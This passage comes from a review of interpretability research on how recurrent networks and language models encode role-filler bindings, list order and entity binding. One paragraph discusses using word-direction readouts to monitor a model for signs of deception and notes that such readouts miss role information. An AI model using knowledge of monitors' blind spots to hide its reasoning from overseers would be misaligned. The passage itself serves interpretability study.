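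Finally, the researchers used activation patching. They gave a model the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" to complete, and replaced one of the model's vectors with the corresponding vector from a prompt about a linguist. They then repeated the experiment with replacements computed from the formula, much like the constituent edits of McCoy and colleagues. In each of three language models, the effects of the two kinds of replacement had a correlation above 0.999 across all layers and tokens.

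None of these results requires a word to have the same filler vector in every role. If "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had unrelated vectors, sentences that differ only in their subject would still differ by a constant amount, so the analogies and patches would work as before. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the derived readouts point to shared fillers, since the readouts for all roles use the same matrix F. But their sentence formulas had at least 128 entries per filler vector for 82 words, and four entries per role vector for three roles, so they could represent every word-role pair separately, as the full-size Othello probe could for its own pairs.

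Zhang and McCoy also left six pairings of a number with a position out of the fitting data. The formula still gave the right output for 94 per cent of the lists that contained at least one of these pairings, ranging from 82 per cent for a GRU that copied lists to 100 per cent for the ordinary recurrent networks. But most of the test lists probably contained only one withheld pairing, and for a single pairing the baseline of McCoy and colleagues is 100 per cent.

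The test sentences were also uniform, with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and only five verbs. Since the first noun was always the subject, the results cannot distinguish grammatical role from word position.

### Position as magnitude

Some networks store order in a way that linear readouts miss. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks used the same directions for a symbol wherever it occurred, and marked its position by the size of its contribution. A simplified version of this code is

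h = x₁ + 0.4 x₂ + 0.16 x₃ + …

With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the list BAB becomes (0.4, 1.16). The second entry is larger, so the network outputs B and subtracts it, which leaves (0.4, 0.16). The first entry is now larger, so the network outputs A and subtracts 0.4A. This leaves (0, 0.16), which gives the final B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.

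To see why a linear readout fails, we can arrange the eight possible lists by the first entry of their codes:

| List | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |

The second entry is always 1.56 minus the first, so a linear readout with a threshold can only cut this row in two. A cut between 0.56 and 1 identifies the first symbol. But the last symbol alternates between B and A along the row, so no single cut can identify it.

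The next table gives the results, in per cent, for trained networks of different sizes. The magnitude probe removes symbols one by one, as the network does. The last two columns show how often chosen symbols were successfully edited by replacing a separate set of directions for each position or by adding a suitably scaled difference between two symbols.

| Entries in hidden vector | Network's accuracy | Linear readout | Magnitude probe | Edit by direction | Edit by magnitude |
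|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 1 | 97 | 0 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 31 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| 512 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Small networks can benefit from using magnitudes because 30 symbols and nine positions make 270 pairs, far more than the 64 entries available. The decoder's design also affects the code a network learns. In another experiment, the decoder no longer received the symbol it had just written, so it could not easily remove layers. Networks with 64 entries then learned codes from which a linear readout recovered 89 per cent of the lists.

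Zhang and McCoy reply that role–filler sums can also capture codes of this kind. The simplified code supports their claim, because it multiplies each symbol by a role vector with a single entry (1, 0.4 or 0.16) and adds the results. It is still a role–filler sum, although linear unbinding fails because the roles are not independent. The magnitude edits in the trained networks scaled each entry of the vector separately, which amounts to the entry-by-entry binding that McCoy, Linzen and colleagues had tried as an alternative to the full tensor product.

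Zhang and McCoy also cite evidence from their own GRUs and LSTMs, where readouts could not fully recover the lists but vectors built from the formula gave the right output at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The hardest numbers to read were mostly those the decoder had to write late, as we would expect if they were stored at a smaller scale. However, the vectors in these networks had 256 entries, and Zhang and McCoy did not fit the formula to the small networks in which Csordás and colleagues found the clearest magnitude codes.

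The failure of a linear readout is therefore not evidence against a role–filler sum. But a sum whose roles are coded by magnitude is harder to inspect, because we have to recover the symbols in order, and one mistake can cause errors in the symbols that follow. Csordás and colleagues note that magnitude codes suit only tasks that use a list in order or in reverse. They suspect that large language models may use similar codes because they have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this.

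### Roles and the part of a vector that reads as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a way to read part of a language model's hidden vector as words. For each token in the vocabulary, their method finds a direction that on average raises the model's score for that token. The tokens with the most active directions form a list of words. Such lists could help people monitor a model for signs of deception before it answers. But the list would be the same whether the model planned to deceive the user or the user planned to deceive the model, unless this part of the vector also encodes roles.

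Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether it does. They used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", and varied the order and construction so that a noun's position did not reveal its role. They trained linear readouts on the vector at the end of each sentence to predict whether a given noun was the agent or the patient. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions; guessing would give 50.

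| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything except the word directions | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random directions, same number | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Word directions | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The word part had only 16 directions per sentence, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. But random directions did slightly better, which suggests the word directions hold no special information about roles. Nonlinear readouts, including one that multiplied entries together, did not improve accuracy.

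The high scores for the whole vector come from readouts tested on the noun pairs they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28 per cent. They attribute this to the set-up of the test. A role–filler sum would also lead us to expect trouble here. If "doctor" and "nurse" exchange roles, the sum changes by

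(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient).

Swapping the roles of "driver" and "passenger" changes the tensor-product representation by (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). Whether a readout trained on the same swap for "doctor" and "nurse" responds correctly to this change depends on the dot product of doctor − nurse with driver − passenger, which can be positive, negative or zero. A readout can therefore transfer poorly between nouns even when they share role vectors. At the noun's own token, readouts of the whole vector did transfer, but weakly, with 59 to 64 per cent correct.

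Removing directions gave more mixed results. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at the noun's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the model's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent. It still correctly answered 92 per cent of questions about which person matched a professional cue. Removing random directions did not have this effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

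Pushing vectors along a fitted role direction changed the binding no more than control pushes did, but this negative result is weak because a check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models. The decoding results are clearer. Someone who reads only the list of words would miss role information that a trained readout easily finds in the rest of the vector.

### Binding entities across a context

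A role–filler sum places several bound pairs in one vector. A transformer can also keep the elements in separate token vectors and mark which of them belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts that, for example, place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and country:

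- vector at the name: f(name) + b(k)
- vector at the country: g(country) + c(k).

Here k is the number of the pair. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many texts to estimate the difference between the first and second tags, then swapped the two countries' tags. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy, judged against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, as expected if each person now had the other's country. Swapping the names' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes also worked on the countries task, giving 71 per cent accuracy with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent.

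These tags bind by addition, which works here only because each token keeps its own vector. We can still describe each vector as a small role–filler sum, such as Thailand ⊗ country + second ⊗ tag, like the vectors in the transformer that Smolensky and colleagues programmed by hand. But no vector has to contain a product of Bob and Thailand, because attention can connect them by comparing their tags. Inspecting one vector at a time may therefore not reveal the connection.

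*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that a small subspace encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part of the vector changes which attributes the model binds to which entities. But *Mixing Mechanisms* found that position accounted for only about 20 per cent of a model's behaviour in the middle of a list of 20 groups of entities, and it identified two other signals that models use. If the text says that Ann loves pie and the question is "Who loves pie?", a model can look for the group that contains "pie", or it can use a pointer to the answer, "Ann". The pointer is useful because "Ann" comes before "pie" in the text, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain "pie". A simplified model with all three signals reproduced the language model's next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

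*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates the order and word signals in the vectors that attention compares. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which models bound the attribute directly to the entity instead of using tags. A probe designed for one binding method could therefore miss the others.

Reading roles and fillers is harder when the facts change during a text, as when someone swaps the contents of two boxes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies a single swap and cautions that its edits assume an approximately linear code, so they may underestimate a mechanism that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models tend to gather the relevant facts when asked about a box, instead of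 updating a full record after every step. The hidden vectors may then never contain a role–filler sum of what is in each box, even if the model answers every question correctly.
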